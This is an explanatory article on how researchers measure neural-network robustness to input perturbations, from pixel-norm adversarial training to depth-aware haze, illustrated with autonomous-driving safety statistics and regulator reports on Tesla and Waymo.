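# Measuring neural network robustness to context-sensitive input perturbations at varying granularity

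## What robustness to a changed input means

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes on examples until the outputs are useful. Its robustness is the extent to which its outputs stay correct when the inputs change. This matters most outside the laboratory. A car's camera system may recognise every pedestrian in the photographs its makers collected, but it must also recognise pedestrians at dusk, in rain, and half hidden behind a van whose shape appears in none of the photographs.

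Researchers measure a neural network's robustness by making controlled changes to its input, called input perturbations, and checking whether the output stays correct. Some perturbations follow one fixed rule whatever the picture shows, such as adding the same kind of noise everywhere. Others are context-sensitive, meaning they depend on what is in the picture, such as lengthening a table or darkening the sky. Perturbations also differ in granularity, which is the scope of the change, from a whole object down to a single pixel.

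### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier is a network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. It takes the picture as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 512 by 512 pixels has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), or 786,432 in all. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, write the classifier as a function f that maps each such picture to a list of real numbers, one score per class. For ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, f gives 1,000 scores. A last step usually rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The class with the highest score is the prediction.

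Training sets the adjustable numbers, called parameters and written θ. A loss function l(x, y; θ) is large when the network gives the correct class y of picture x a low score, and small when it gives that class a high one. The aim, as Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, state it, is to choose θ so as to minimise the expected loss

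E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎~P₀ [ l(x, y; θ) ]

where P₀ is the training distribution: the probabilities with which pictures and their labels turn up in the source of the training data. Nobody knows P₀ exactly. In practice developers average the loss over the labelled pictures they have, and lower that average by many small adjustments to θ.

A low average on those pictures is a good sign for new pictures only if the new pictures also come from P₀ and are drawn independently of one another. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. When this assumption holds, accuracy on held-out pictures (ones the developers kept back from training) is a fair estimate of accuracy in use. A camera on a moving car violates both conditions, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and the first snowfall changes what the frames contain.

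A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. Held-out pictures cannot reveal one because they come from the same source as the training pictures. Dunn and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which accuracy fell drastically under modest shifts. They attribute this partly to features that correlate with the right answer in the training data but not after the shift.

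### The size of a pixel change

The simplest perturbation adds a number to each pixel value. If x is the original picture and δ is the list of added numbers, the new picture is x + δ. Researchers measure the size of δ with a norm, a rule that turns the list into one number. The two most common norms are the L2 norm, or Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L-infinity norm, which is the largest single change, ignoring its sign.

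Take a picture of four grey pixels, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white: x = (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8). Suppose first that every pixel brightens a little, so that δ = (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Then

- L2 = √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = √0.04 = 0.2
- L-infinity = 0.1

Now suppose that only the first pixel brightens, and by more, so that δ = (0.2, 0, 0, 0). Then

- L2 = √(0.2²) = 0.2
- L-infinity = 0.2

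The two changes are equally large by the L2 norm. By the L-infinity norm, the second is twice as large as the first, and a limit of 0.1 would allow the even brightening but forbid the bright spot. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) lists a third measure beside these two, L0, which counts the altered pixels. The first change alters four pixels and the second alters one.

The norms differ much more on real photographs. If every one of the 786,432 values in a 512-by-512 picture changes by a hundredth of the brightness range, which few people would notice, the L2 norm of the change is almost 9. Turning 26 pixels from black to white gives about the same L2 norm.

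Norms are popular because they are fast to compute, and a search for damaging changes needs a great many of them. Their use also assumes that a change with a small norm leaves a picture looking the same to people. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) disputes this. Rotating or shifting a picture very slightly produces a large pixel distance but almost no visible difference, while the pixel distance between two pictures from different categories can be very small. The norm also gives every pixel equal weight, although people rely more on some pixels than on others, such as those along edges.

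### Adversarial training

Some changes with a very small norm do a great deal of damage. An input that someone has altered on purpose to mislead a model is an adversarial example, and adversarial training is the standard defence against it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the procedure its usual mathematical form. With S as the set of allowed changes, they choose θ to solve

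min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of l(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The inner part looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer part tunes the parameters so that even this change does little harm. In practice the formula becomes a loop:

1. Take a training picture and compute, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
2. Move every pixel value a small step in the harmful direction. If the total change now exceeds the bound, pull it back to the bound. Do this several times.
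3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered picture, keeping the original label.
4. Go on to the next picture and search afresh, since the parameters have moved and the old harmful changes may no longer be harmful.

On the four-pixel picture, suppose the bound is 0.1 in the L-infinity norm, and the loss rises when the second pixel darkens and the other three brighten. One full step gives δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1). This change has the same L2 norm (0.2) and L-infinity norm (0.1) as the even brightening, but its direction makes it more damaging.

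The repeated search in step 2 is called projected gradient descent, and it is slow. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a comparison of training methods, ran ten steps of 2/255 within a bound of 8/255, where 255 is the full range of a pixel value. One pass through the training data took 30 seconds with this search, compared with 3 seconds for ordinary training of the same network.

To test whether the search finds the worst change, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures and found that the final losses were close together. They conjecture that no other method relying on the same gradient information would do much better, but concede that isolated, much worse points could exist. A network that withstands the search has therefore passed a hard test, but this does not prove that it is robust. A classifier trained in this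 way against bounded changes to pixel values is called a pixel-robust classifier.

### Worst case and average case

For a given picture and a bound on changes to it, robustness can mean two things. Worst-case robustness is whether the answer stays correct under every change within the bound, and we test it by searching for a change that causes an error. Average-case robustness is how often the answer stays correct when changes come at random from a stated distribution, which we test by sampling.

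Worst-case and random changes can give very different robustness results for the same network. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, with standard methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 94.85% of the unaltered test pictures correctly. Against a twenty-step gradient search for changes that cause errors, its accuracy fell to 0.0%. Under random noise of up to 8/255 per pixel value, with 100 samples for each picture, its answer stayed correct 97.64% of the time.

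That last figure covers only the pictures that the network originally classified correctly. Counting the others as failures lowers it to about 92.6%. This barely weakens the contrast, because harmful changes exist around practically every picture but fewer than 3% of the random draws hit one. The average also depends heavily on the strength of the noise. At 0.12, roughly four times the original strength, the share of correct answers dropped to 47.07%, so an average-case figure means almost nothing unless the noise distribution and radius are reported with it.

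The appropriate measure of robustness depends on the source of the perturbations. Worst-case performance matters against an attacker, who will search for inputs that make the network fail. For perturbations such as rain, which nobody chooses in order to cause errors, average performance seems to be the better guide. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a middle position called probabilistic robustness, which requires the network to be right on most perturbations but tolerates a small proportion of errors.

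Worst-case search is useful in safety testing even when there is no attacker. Dunn and colleagues point out that an attack amounts to the worst distribution shift within the allowed set of changes, and they search for failures to learn which shifts a model could not withstand. A failure found this way shows that a weakness exists, but not how often anyone would encounter it in practice.

### Knowing the right answer

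All of this assumes that somebody knows the correct answer for the changed picture. In software testing, an oracle is whatever supplies the correct output for a test, and the test oracle problem is that often there isn't one. The problem is acute for image classifiers because, as Dunn and colleagues observe in their 2021 paper, a program that labeled every picture correctly would make the classifier unnecessary. People can supply labels, but paying them to label every new test picture costs too much.

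The usual solution is to start with a picture whose label is known and change it only in ways that should not affect the label. A perturbation function t(x, p) takes a picture x and a setting p and returns a new picture. A constraint limits p to settings for which the tester assumes the correct label stays the same. If p satisfies the constraint and the classifier's prediction on t(x, p) differs from the known label, the tester has found a fault.

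For pixel changes, t(x, p) is x + p, and the norm of p must stay below some small number ε. For artificial fog, p could be the density, up to a set maximum. For rotation, p is the angle. Rotating by ten degrees is harmless for nearly any picture, but rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9.

A change is label-preserving if it leaves the correct answer the same. The constraint on the change is meant to guarantee this but sometimes fails. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) altered handwritten digits to change what a person would read while staying within a bound on pixel changes. They asked 40 people to label the results. With an L-infinity bound of 0.3, which is customary for this dataset, 21% of the edits changed the digit. When they instead limited the number of altered pixels (the median was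 25), 55% did. A classifier that keeps its original answer for such an image passes the robustness test even though that answer is now wrong.

Researchers working with photographs shrink the bound until this hardly ever happens, but that narrows the test. Dunn and colleagues note that a test with a bound of ε on each pixel value can reveal only failures to ignore changes of up to ε per pixel. Changing a car's position or colour in the image falls far outside that bound.

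Labelled test pictures can also come from a generator, a neural network trained to produce new images that resemble its training data. Its input z is a list of random numbers, usually drawn from a bell curve. A stack of layers, g = gₙ ∘ … ∘ g₂ ∘ g₁, turns this list into a picture, and each layer works on the output of the one before. The numbers that pass between layers are called activations. In a generative adversarial network, which both papers by Dunn and colleagues use, a second network is trained to tell generated pictures from real ones, while the generator is trained to produce pictures that the second network misclassifies as real.

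A conditional generator takes a class label along with the random numbers, so in principle the correct label for each picture, such as "volcano", is known in advance. In their 2020 experiments, Dunn and colleagues had human judges check the generated pictures before counting any result. In a typical batch of about 192, the majority vote rejected about 53 because they did not show the intended class. More than a quarter of the labels were therefore wrong before any perturbation, so a careful test seems to need the human check.

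### Noise and a shadow

A colour photograph of a street, 512 by 512 pixels, shows a parked van in afternoon sun. In one altered version, every pixel value goes up or down at random by 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, the sun is lower and the van's shadow reaches further across the road, darkening 4,096 pixels, one sixty-fourth of the picture, by 0.2. Both changes have an L2 norm of about 22.2, but their L-infinity norms are 0.025 and 0.2, so only the noise falls within an L-infinity bound of 8/255, or about 0.031.

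The noise looks like faint grain from a cheap sensor and would look the same on any other photograph, whereas the shadow depends on the van and the position of the sun in this one. Such shadows are common on clear days, and this one puts a dark edge on the road where a network might have learned to predict a kerb.

Changing the norm does not help. Scattering the shadow's darkening over 4,096 randomly chosen pixels leaves the number of altered pixels, the L2 norm and the L-infinity norm unchanged, but it produces a speckle that never occurs on a real street. Dunn and colleagues make the same point with an image of a table. For their purposes, darkening a connected patch so that the table becomes longer is far more interesting than almost any other change of similar size to the same pixels.

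## Why training data cannot cover every deployment condition

Four arguments suggest that developers cannot collect training data that covers everything a network will meet. The arguments differ in strength, and none proves that a network will fail on a scene merely because its training data contained nothing like it. Collecting more data is still a sensible first response to most failures. A developer who worries about long shadows, for example, can send a car out on clear evenings to photograph some, and the same remedy works for rain, snow and unfamiliar vans.

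### Too many combinations

Suppose 12 factors describe a street scene (weather, time of day, road surface, type of vehicle ahead and so on) and each can take five values. If the values combine freely, there are 5¹² = 244,140,625 different scenes. Two more such factors bring the total to about 6.1 billion.

There are far fewer pairs of values. Twelve factors form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, and each pair of factors has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,650 in all. Software testers often aim for pairwise coverage, where every such combination occurs in at least one test. Each picture fixes all 12 factors, so it covers 66 combinations.

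Take a smaller case with three factors: light (day or night), road (dry or wet) and pavement (empty or crowded). There are eight possible scenes, but four of them contain every pair of values:

- day, dry, empty
- day, wet, crowded
- night, dry, crowded
- night, wet, empty

When pictures vary in 12 factors with five values each, a test set needs at least 25 pictures to include every pair of values from different factors, because any two factors have 25 combinations. A well-chosen set of 45 is enough. If a network fails whenever the sun is low and the road is wet, at least one of those 45 pictures has both conditions, so the test will catch the failure.

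Pairwise coverage can miss failures that require three conditions at once. The four-scene list has no crowded pavement on a wet night, so a network that fails only when all three conditions meet would pass. The 12-factor version has 27,500 combinations of three values, and 45 pictures can contain at most 9,900 of them, or 36%. One picture per pair is also weak evidence, since the network may get that picture right by chance. The method also covers only the factors somebody thought to list, which are unlikely to include a mattress that has fallen off a roof rack.

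The count of 244 million is a weaker argument about training data than it seems. One camera running at 30 frames per second records that many frames in about 94 days. Most of those frames would repeat a few common scenes, but that problem comes from how unevenly scenes occur, not from how many there are. The count does rule out a complete catalogue of scenes, but it is not obvious that a network needs one. A network that has learned from wet roads and from dark roads may well cope with a wet road in the dark.

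### Rare events

How rare an event is determines how far a car must drive before its record means anything. Let λ be the average number of such events per mile, and suppose that they occur independently. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−λn) when λ is small. To claim with 95% confidence that a car's true rate is below λ, we need a failure-free run so long that a car with rate λ would complete it only 5% of the time:

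e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. People in the United States died in traffic at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013, so λ = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and

n = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. At the time of this estimate, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

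The 275 million miles are enough only if the fleet causes no deaths. If the test plan allows for one death, the same calculation gives about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with 96 deaths over that distance, to estimate the death rate to within 20% rather than only show that it is below a limit.

The blog Driverless Future argues that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people. This seems right, since deaths in the same crash are not independent. With the blog's figures of 32,166 fatal crashes and 35,091 deaths, this change lowers the human failure rate by about 8% and raises the required distance to roughly 300 million miles.

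Less serious events are much easier to measure than the rarest and worst ones. Reported injuries occur about 77 times per 100 million miles, so a failure-free run of under 4 million miles would be enough to assess them.

The formula used above for testing also applies to collecting training data. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of unusual scene, each occurring on average once in 100 million miles. A fleet that records 100 million miles has a chance of e⁻¹, or 37%, of missing any particular kind. It will therefore miss about 370 of the thousand, and cars in use will encounter one of those missing kinds roughly every 270,000 miles. Recording another 100 million miles would reduce the number missing to about 135.

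Rare events are hard to learn from even when the data contain them. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) define the "curse" as events of interest being so improbable that most available data hold very little information about them. They analyze the gradient, the list of numbers that gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter. Each training step estimates it from a batch of examples.

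Let P be the probability that an example is safety-critical. Liu and Feng compare the ordinary estimate of the gradient with one that sets the contribution of every non-critical example to zero. They assume that non-critical examples contribute nothing on average, so both estimates are correct on average, and that gradients are typically about as large on critical examples as on the rest. Under these assumptions, the variance of the ordinary estimate, which measures how much it fluctuates from batch to batch, is at least 1/P times that of the other estimate. If one example in a million is critical, this ratio is at least a million, and only about one in a thousand batches of 1,000 examples would contain a critical example.

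Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential in the rarity of the event. But they define rarity as the logarithm of 1/P, where P is the event's probability, so the growth is only proportional to 1/P.

The assumption that ordinary examples contribute nothing is doubtful for image recognition. A network learns what pedestrians look like from thousands of uneventful pictures of them, and this helps it recognise one who steps out from behind a van. Liu and Feng illustrate the assumption with a different task, in which a network learns to steer simulated traffic to make a car under test crash. Uneventful driving is almost useless for that task. They add that the assumption is not strictly necessary in practice, but without something close to it the factor of a million has no clear basis.

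Their practical observations seem to me more troubling than the theorem, one might say, because they need no such assumption.

 

Non-critical examples in driving data often outnumber critical ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for rebalancing a data set usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. The imbalance grows as cars become safer, because they encounter fewer critical events for developers to learn from.

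### A world that changes after collection

Even a complete record of last year's roads would go out of date. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for catching a network's errors while it runs, sorts the resulting problems by what has changed. In a covariate shift, the image looks different but contains the same kinds of thing, as when there is fog or a camera sensor develops a fault. In a semantic shift, familiar kinds of object appear with unfamiliar attributes or in unfamiliar positions, as when a pedestrian detector trained in summer is used on people in winter clothes, or a truck lies on its side.

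A novelty is something that belongs to none of the network's classes. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road when the network was trained on Cityscapes, a standard collection of street scenes that has no class for dogs. Any class the network assigns to the dog will therefore be wrong.

Some of these changes recur every year, so a developer who records for twelve months will have pictures of people in winter coats. Others are new, such as a scooter model that went on sale last month or a lane that a road crew closed overnight. Retraining can address these only after they have appeared. Each gap in the training data is therefore temporary, and how much it matters depends on how quickly the developer notices and responds. This is a good reason to test again after release.

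### More of the same data

Extra training data helps most when it differs from the data a developer already has. Suppose a company records its training data in a city where 99 of every 100 stationary buses stand at a marked bus stop. A network can do well there by using the markings to tell whether a bus is stationary. The markings are a spurious feature, meaning that they correlate with the right answer in the training data but do not determine it.

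If the dataset grows from 1,000 stationary buses to a million, the number that break the pattern grows from 10 to 10,000. The shortcut still gives the wrong answer for 1% of stationary buses, so the average loss penalises it no more heavily than before. Testing on held-out pictures from the same city will not expose the shortcut either, because they share the pattern.

Collecting more data from the same source may help a network handle rare cases, but not cases the source never contains. Ten images of a stationary bus in unusual places may teach a network nothing, but 10,000 could well be enough for it to learn what a stationary bus looks like anywhere. A fleet that stays parked in fog, however, will never record fog, no matter how many million miles it drives in sunshine.

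### The operational design domain

Developers do not have to prepare a car for everything, because a driving system is approved to operate only under a set of conditions called its operational design domain. These may include road types, speeds, area, weather and time of day. A robotaxi company might approve its cars for mapped city streets in dry weather and keep them in the depot when it snows.

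With such limits, the developer no longer needs pictures of snow. If the limits leave three permitted values for each of the 12 factors instead of five, the number of possible scenes drops from 244 million to 531,441, and the number of pairs from 1,650 to 594.

Restricting a car to an operational design domain, such as dry, mapped streets, does not exclude unusual events such as an overturned truck. Ferreira and colleagues consider it impossible to validate a complete operational design domain because images have so many dimensions. The weather can also change during a journey and take the car outside its domain. Either the car or a person supervising it has to detect this, and the car may have to do so using cameras that the weather has impaired.

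### Glare, flood water and closed freeways

Documents from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, describe examples of this in deployed systems. Those from an open investigation concern an alleged defect, whereas in a recall report the manufacturer itself describes the defect.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver assistance system that relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. NHTSA began investigating crashes in poor visibility in October 2024 and moved to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, in March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage, counts nine incidents, one of them fatal. It reports that in the crashes reviewed, FSD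 failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, failed to alert the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

NHTSA writes that the data "raise concerns" about how FSD copes with glare and with things in the air that block the view. It has opened an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026) but has not yet determined whether this is a safety defect. In August the agency was still collecting answers from Tesla, and in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) it gave the company more time for some of them. It was also examining whether six more crashes were related, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*.

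Tesla concluded that an updated version of the detection software might have affected three of the nine incidents. The company has publicly claimed that a new way of reading the cameras eliminates the effect of glare, but NHTSA did not know when Tesla had installed it or in which cars. Nine incidents are not enough to give a failure rate, and NHTSA also suspects under-reporting, because limitations in Tesla's data and labels prevented crashes from being identified uniformly.

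On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict when and where its cars could drive, narrowing the operational design domain after a car had exposed a gap in it. Waymo then recalled all 3,791 affected driving systems. A permanent remedy was still in development when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall.

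In June, Waymo recalled its cars again after several drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). NHTSA's acknowledgement letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), lists 3,871 affected units. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

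The evidence does not support blaming all three failures on gaps in the training data. The car at the flood detected the water and then made a bad decision. If glare makes a camera record only white, the car ahead is not in the image, and training the network on more images with glare would not help. The failure to recognise a construction zone fits the missing-data explanation best, but Waymo names another possible cause. The cases do show that systems already on the road handle some ordinary conditions badly.

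### Larger fleets, simulated scenes and generalisation

Fleets have grown a great deal since Kalra and Paddock made their calculation. At the pace they assumed, 3,871 robotaxis would cover 275 million miles in about four months, though 8.8 billion would still take ten years. The 3.2 million Teslas in NHTSA's investigation would reach 275 million after driving only 86 miles each. These comparisons are generous because robotaxis stop to charge, a supervised car's record includes its driver's corrections, and a major software update arguably restarts the count. Even so, the largest fleets would no longer need decades to collect enough failure-free miles.

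Waymo claims 92% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, according to *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026). The comparison is the company's own, but it illustrates that a system can have documented blind spots and still have a low overall crash rate.

A large fleet can also record selectively. Liu and Feng mention Tesla's proposed "shadow mode", which compares what the human driver does with what the software would have done and picks out the disagreements. Unlike driving further, this could raise the share of unusual scenes in the data. Liu and Feng found no details of it in the published literature.

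Developers can also create rare scenes in a conventional simulator or with a world model, a generator that learns from recordings how a scene develops over time. Single pictures are even easier to produce. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to find large rocks in pictures from NASA's Mars rovers, then used an image generator to add a dust storm, a condition absent from the available data. The storm made the network miss rocks, a failure that more testing on the original pictures would not have revealed.

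With no real dust storm in the data, developers cannot check the artificial one against it, and the network might cope better or worse with the real thing. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) makes a similar point about driving simulators, whose realism limits what a test in them can establish. A generator trained only on a fleet's own recordings may also lack the conditions missing from those recordings. A developer who generates 10,000 floods can find out how a car behaves in them, but not how often the car will encounter one.

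The best reply to all four arguments is that the purpose of training is to produce a network that can give correct outputs for inputs it has never seen. Liu and Feng point out that people typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours, though the comparison is a little unfair because learner drivers already have many years of experience of the world. They suggest that models trained on both pictures and text might provide some comparable general knowledge, although such models still sometimes produce made-up information. Lambertenghi and colleagues used a more modest method, making a driving model more robust by training it further on perturbed pictures.

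A network may succeed or fail in conditions missing from its training data. For example, a network that has learned from wet roads and from dark roads may or may not handle a wet road in the dark. To find out, a developer has to find or make a picture of one and check the network's answer.

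## What makes a perturbation context-sensitive

Researchers who test perception systems use the word "context" for at least three things: the objects in a picture, extra information about the scene such as distances, and the place where the system will operate. A perturbation can be contextual in one of these senses and not in another. For example, a flat layer of haze is contextual in the third sense for a car that will drive in foggy valleys, but not in the first two, because the same formula produces it on every picture regardless of the objects or distances. Two papers that report "contextual" robustness may therefore have measured different things.

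### The objects in the picture

Dunn and colleagues (2020) define context-sensitive changes as those specific to the semantics of the local objects in an image, such as their shape, position, size, pose, colour and texture. They produce these changes by altering activations inside a generator. They describe older, hand-written filters that recolour, rotate or blur an image, or add artificial fog, as context-insensitive.

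A formal version of this distinction needs some care, because every program that edits pictures is a fixed rule of some kind, including one that finds tables and lengthens them. Let xᵢ be the value of pixel i, let N(i) be a small window of pixels around it, and let p be the setting of the perturbation. A context-insensitive rule computes each new pixel value as

x′ᵢ = hₚ(i, x_N(i))

where the formula hₚ is the same for every picture. A context-sensitive rule has the form

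x′ᵢ = hₚ(i, x_N(i), s)

where s is some fact about the scene, such as which object the pixel belongs to, how far away that object is or where the sun stands, and the result really does vary with s.

Two street photographs can have an identical patch of mid-grey in the same position, where the patch is asphalt in one and the side of a van in the other. At a given setting, a context-insensitive rule turns both patches into the same new patch. A rule that darkens only the road is context-sensitive because it changes the asphalt patch but not the van patch. For random noise, the setting includes the particular random draw.

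Whether a perturbation is context-sensitive also depends on how the tester chooses its setting. The gradient search used in adversarial training is context-insensitive, even though it finds a different list of changes δ for every picture. Adding δ is the same operation each time, and the search picks δ for its effect on the network's loss, whatever objects the picture contains. If a tester instead darkens a rectangle by 20% and places it by eye where a van's shadow would fall, her procedure is context-sensitive because the van determines where the rectangle goes, although her formula is still context-insensitive.

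Automatic exposure is a borderline case under this definition. It brightens the whole picture when the scene is dark, so the same grey patch can come out differently in two photographs even though the camera has not identified any objects. This counts as context-sensitive because the formula uses a small window, but most people would call it a global filter. The label matters little as long as the tester reports what the change was.

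### Haze that thickens with distance

In *Putting Image Manipulations in Context*, Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018) use "contextual information" to mean depth, which they take from stereo images. They tested several person detectors and introduced two perturbations that use depth to simulate haze and defocus more realistically.

Stereo depth comes from two cameras mounted side by side. The closer an object is, the more its position shifts between the two pictures. Its distance is the focal length in pixels, times the gap between the cameras, divided by the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 30 centimetres, an object 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels and one 100 metres away shifts by 3.

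Haze scatters light on its way to the camera, so a distant object loses more of its own light than a near one and takes on more of the haze's colour. Kar, Yeo and colleagues, in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, use the standard optical model, which gives the hazy pixel value I′ as

I′ = I·exp(−βd) + A(1 − exp(−βd))

where I is the clear value, d is the distance to whatever the pixel shows, A is the brightness of the haze and β is its density. At β = 0.02 per metre, an object at 10 metres keeps exp(−0.2), or 82%, of its own light. An object at 100 metres keeps exp(−2), or 14%.

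Suppose two pedestrians, one 10 metres away and the other 100 metres away, wear coats of brightness 0.2 in front of a road of brightness 0.5. In clear air, the contrast between coat and road is 0.3 for both. Haze adds the same brightness to a coat and to the road right behind it, so the added brightness cancels out of the contrast, which is 0.3·exp(−βd) at distance d. The table compares this with a flat haze that removes half of every pixel's own light.

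| Distance | Own light kept at β = 0.02 | Contrast, depth-aware haze | Contrast, flat haze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 82% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 35 m | 50% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 100 m | 14% | 0.04 | 0.15 |

Flat haze uses the same formula but applies one distance to the whole image. In this example, it is correct only for objects about 35 metres away. It makes the near pedestrian too faint and gives the far one almost four times the contrast that real haze would leave. A detector could therefore pass a test with flat haze and still miss the far pedestrian in real haze.

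Depth-aware haze is context-sensitive by the grey-patch test. With a haze brightness of 0.9, a patch of brightness 0.5 becomes 0.57 at 10 metres and 0.85 at 100 metres. The haze fits Dunn and colleagues' wording less well, because it affects a person and a lamp post at the same distance in the same way. But depth is a property of the scene, so it seems reasonable to call the change context-sensitive and to add that it depends only on geometry.

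Defocus also depends on distance. For an ordinary lens focused at distance d₀, the width of the blur at distance d is roughly proportional to |1/d − 1/d₀|. With the focus at 10 metres, the relative blur widths are 0.1 for a cyclist at 5 metres, 0.05 for a van at 20 metres and 0.09 for a house at 100 metres. Kar and colleagues simulate this by splitting the scene into layers by depth, blurring each layer by its own amount and recombining them.

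### Flat and depth-aware versions compared

A person detector draws a box around each suspected person and gives the box a strength between 0 and 1. The operator sets a threshold and ignores boxes below it. If haze weakens the box around a real pedestrian, the operator can lower the threshold to keep detecting her, but this also causes more false alarms.

Pezzementi and colleagues measured how many more false alarms a detector must be allowed in order to detect a person in an altered picture. In a 2018 blog post, *Putting image manipulations in context*, co-author Philip Koopman gave figures for a detector called MS-CNN. In the pictures where moderate blur or haze changed the result most, the false alarm rate needed to detect the person rose by three to five orders of magnitude. A detector that had raised one false alarm in 10,000 pictures would then raise between one in every ten pictures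 and ten in each picture. These figures come from the worst examples, so they don't measure the effect on the average picture.

Barely perceptible changes caused catastrophic drops in performance with both the standard and the depth-aware perturbations. Pezzementi and colleagues also found that in some cases they could predict robustness to the depth-aware version without any depth information. A tester with a single camera and a small budget may therefore need only the standard perturbations to identify fragile detectors. However, a tester who has only those results cannot easily tell whether the prediction holds in her case.

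In a broader comparison, Kar and colleagues tested 20 perturbations, most of them based on scene geometry, against Common Corruptions, a widely used set of flat filters. Where a perturbation had a flat counterpart, they adjusted its strength until both versions had the same average SSIM, a score for how similar two pictures look. Otherwise, a difference in the results might only mean that one version was stronger.

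Their main test network estimates surface normals, the directions that visible surfaces face. They computed how strongly its errors under one perturbation correlated with its errors under another. The mean correlation was 0.32 between pairs of flat filters, 0.28 between pairs from the new set, and 0.30 between a flat filter and one from the new set. Kar and colleagues conclude that the new set overlaps little with the old one, which is fair, but flat filters overlap about as little with each other. Most of the pairs averaged are also of unlike perturbations, such as fog and motion blur, so the averages do not establish how well errors under flat fog predict errors under depth-aware fog.

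Their defocus results are more direct. They made 200 pictures with a near or far focus and produced the same effects in Adobe After Effects, a commercial program that does this more slowly and more realistically. The network's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80. Errors under flat defocus blur correlated significantly less with errors on the After Effects versions, so for this kind of blur, adding depth made the test better at predicting errors on realistic pictures.

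They also trained networks on perturbed pictures. In the results below, lower is better and the errors are multiplied by 100.

| Training | Error on flat filters | Error on Kar and colleagues' set | Error on After Effects pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbations | 6.43 | 6.13 | 7.84 |
| Flat filters | 5.78 | 5.94 | 6.50 |
| Flat filters and depth-aware changes | 5.32 | 5.42 | 4.94 |

Training on flat filters cut the error on flat filters by 10% but the error on the new set by only 3%. Adding depth-aware changes lowered both by a further 8 or 9%. The large gain on the After Effects pictures is less surprising given that they had artificial defocus, which the depth-aware training also included. On ordinary photographs from another collection, the fully trained network was about as accurate as the one trained without perturbations (an angular error of 24.65 against 24.42).

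For object recognition, classifiers ranked broadly similarly under both sets, with some exceptions. A training method called ANT beat one called AugMix on the flat filters, but the two performed about equally on the new set. The flat test alone would mislead a developer choosing between them.

### Some hard cases

Uniform blur applies the same rule everywhere, so it is context-insensitive under the grey-patch test. It can look context-sensitive because its effect varies from picture to picture. Suppose the rule replaces each pixel in a row with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. On a plain wall where every pixel is 0.2, the values stay at 0.2. At the edge of a door, where the values jump from 0.2 to 0.8, the two pixels on either side of the edge become 0.35 and 0.65. Uniform blur is a realistic model of some faults, such as a film of grease over the whole lens.

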